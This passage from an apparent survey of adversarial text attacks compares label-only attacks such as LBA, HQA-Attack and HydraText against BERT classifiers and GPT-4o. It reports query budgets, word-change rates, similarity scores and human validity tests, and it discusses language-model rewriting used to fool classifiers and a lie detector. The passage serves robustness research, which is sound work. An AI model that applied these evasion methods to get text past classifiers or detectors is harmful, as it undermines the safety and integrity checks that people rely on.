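LBA compares this score with the current version's, adjusts their ratio for the difference in similarity, and uses the result to decide at random whether the new version passes. Better versions are more likely to pass, but worse ones sometimes do too, which lets the search leave a dead end. LBA queries the target only about versions that pass, so it can discard poor ones without using a query. When a version fools the classifier, LBA again tries to restore original words.

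The table shows the share of words changed and the similarity for attacks on BERT with small query budgets. The random start uses part of each budget.

| Dataset and queries | Success rate | GADe | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 90.7% | 31.0%; 0.72 | 21.6%; 0.79 | 25.2%; 0.76 | 14.0%; 0.85 |
| AG News, 100 | 78.0% | 39.3%; 0.67 | 25.4%; 0.79 | 33.7%; 0.72 | 14.3%; 0.85 |
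| Yelp, 200 | 97.1% | 34.2%; 0.69 | 17.2%; 0.86 | 23.7%; 0.79 | 8.2%; 0.93 |
| IMDB, 400 | 87.3% | 22.9%; 0.82 | 14.1%; 0.90 | 17.9%; 0.86 | 4.2%; 0.97 |

LBA clearly improved the trade-off between the two aims when queries were scarce, but its advantage shrank on short texts as the query budget grew. With 150 queries on MR, its similarity was 0.874, nearly the same as HQA-Attack's, although it still changed fewer words (12.1% against 14.4%). On the longer Yelp and IMDB reviews, it kept a clear lead on both measures.

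The success rates seem to contradict the 2026 test by Liang and colleagues, in which label-only attacks with 100 queries fooled BERT far less often. Different rules for counting successes probably explain much of the gap. Guo, Zhong and colleagues count any text that the classifier mislabels, even if the attack changed a third of its words.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the texts and mark which ones it fully understood. On the MR sentences, GPT-4o correctly labelled 66.2% of LBA's texts, 66.1% of TextHoaxer's and 91.5% of the originals. It marked 38.0% of LBA's texts and 34.5% of TextHoaxer's as fully understood. LBA's lead in comprehension was larger on IMDB, where GPT-4o marked 68.0% of its texts as fully understood, against 49.8% for HQA-Attack, the next best. The paper gives no comprehension figures for the originals, so it is unclear how much the attacks reduced comprehension.

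GPT-4o's labels are also an unreliable check of validity, because LBA can fool GPT-4o too. A wrong label may mean that the attack changed the text's sentiment, or that GPT-4o made the same mistake as BERT. The test with ten volunteers suggests that many of the wrong labels reflect real changes in sentiment. When the attacks were limited to 100 queries, the volunteers correctly labelled 70.4% of LBA's MR sentences and 65.2% of HQA-Attack's.

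In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' own test, ten volunteers had correctly labelled 87.4% of HQA-Attack's MR sentences. That test used different texts and volunteers, but the number of queries may also matter. Their main experiments allowed 1,000 queries, which gives the attack far more chances to restore original words.

Multiplying LBA's 93.6% success rate with 100 queries by its 70.4% validity gives about 66%, compared with 61% for HQA-Attack. LBA's figure is close to HydraText's 67%, although HydraText used an average of 272 queries and had access to probabilities. Different readers judged LBA and HydraText, so the figures show only that the two are in the same range.

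Text with a high similarity score can still contain very odd wording. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch and prompt" to "top buttocks and expeditious", which Guo, Zhong and colleagues present as an example of LBA's greater similarity and fluency. HQA-Attack changed the same phrase to "topo furrows and prompt".

HydraText also has a label-only version, which starts its search without a randomly found successful text. Until the label flips, its first objective rewards changing more words and its second rewards changing fewer. Two unsuccessful texts with different numbers of changes therefore never dominate each other, and the solution set keeps both as starting points. Against BERT on MR, this version succeeded on 93.88% of texts with a similarity of 0.748, compared with 89.06% and 0.680 for GADe. It did better than GADe on both aims but used 955 queries per text instead of 544.

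Surprisingly, this version did better on MR than the one with access to probabilities. It took its candidates from a pool of synonyms instead of HowNet, so the pool may have mattered more than the probabilities.

Some attackers use even fewer queries. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute model on 50 texts labelled by the target, then attacked the substitute. With one query per text, they fooled the target on up to 50.81% of texts. Such an attacker can't restore the original words one by one and check whether the target is still fooled, so the text may keep changes that weren't needed.

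### A limit on the number of changed words

The strictest useful limit on changes is a single word, which also makes the search much simpler. A 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word has only 1,000 versions that change one word. An attacker with 1,000 queries can try them all, so if the attack fails, no single replacement among these candidates works.

However, the limit excludes many successful attacks. HydraText changed 10.8% of the words in MR sentences on average, or about two words in a 20-word sentence.

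A one-word limit also doesn't control which word the attacker writes, so it allows "a much performance" and "a heavy date movie". The limit removes candidate texts and adds none, so it can't raise the success rate of an exhaustive search. It only moves the attack to a point on the front with fewer changes and less success. To reach a better point, attackers still have to choose carefully among the remaining texts.

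### Rewriting by language models

When attackers use a language model to rewrite the whole text, they usually prompt it to preserve the meaning and may have a second model check the result. The share of changed words is a poor measure for such a text, because a good paraphrase may use almost none of the original words. The text is better judged by whether it keeps the original message and avoids suspicion.

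The attack in *From Insight to Exploit* fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, but it relied on a language model to check that the rewrites were similar enough, and that model also gave high scores to fragments in a simpler version of the attack. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generates a single adversarial sentence without any output from the target, not even a label. It therefore needs no queries, but the attacker has no successful versions to choose between.

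The best reader evidence for such rewrites comes from the 2026 lie-detector experiment, in which readers judged that Llama 3.3's versions fitted the stories about as well as the originals did. With equal numbers of lies and true statements, Llama's overall success rate would be about 47%, slightly below the 52% for the human rewrites that the researchers kept. Nearly all of Llama's successes were lies that passed as true, which suggests that the detector classified its wording as truthful whatever the statement said. This helps a liar but does not give an attacker general control over the label.

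Rewriting probably improves the trade-off between attack success and suspicion, since readers rarely recognised the LinkedIn posts that a language model had altered. However, the evidence for low suspicion and for high success comes from different texts.

An attacker can also improve the result by asking for several rewrites and choosing among those that fool the classifier. Suppose each rewrite has a 30% chance of fooling the classifier and an independent 80% chance of being valid. An attacker who makes up to ten attempts and stops at the first that fools the classifier gets a valid adversarial text about 78% of the time. This rises to about 94% if the attacker makes all ten attempts and can reliably recognise valid rewrites. If the attacker can't tell valid rewrites from invalid ones, making all ten attempts is no better than stopping at the first success.
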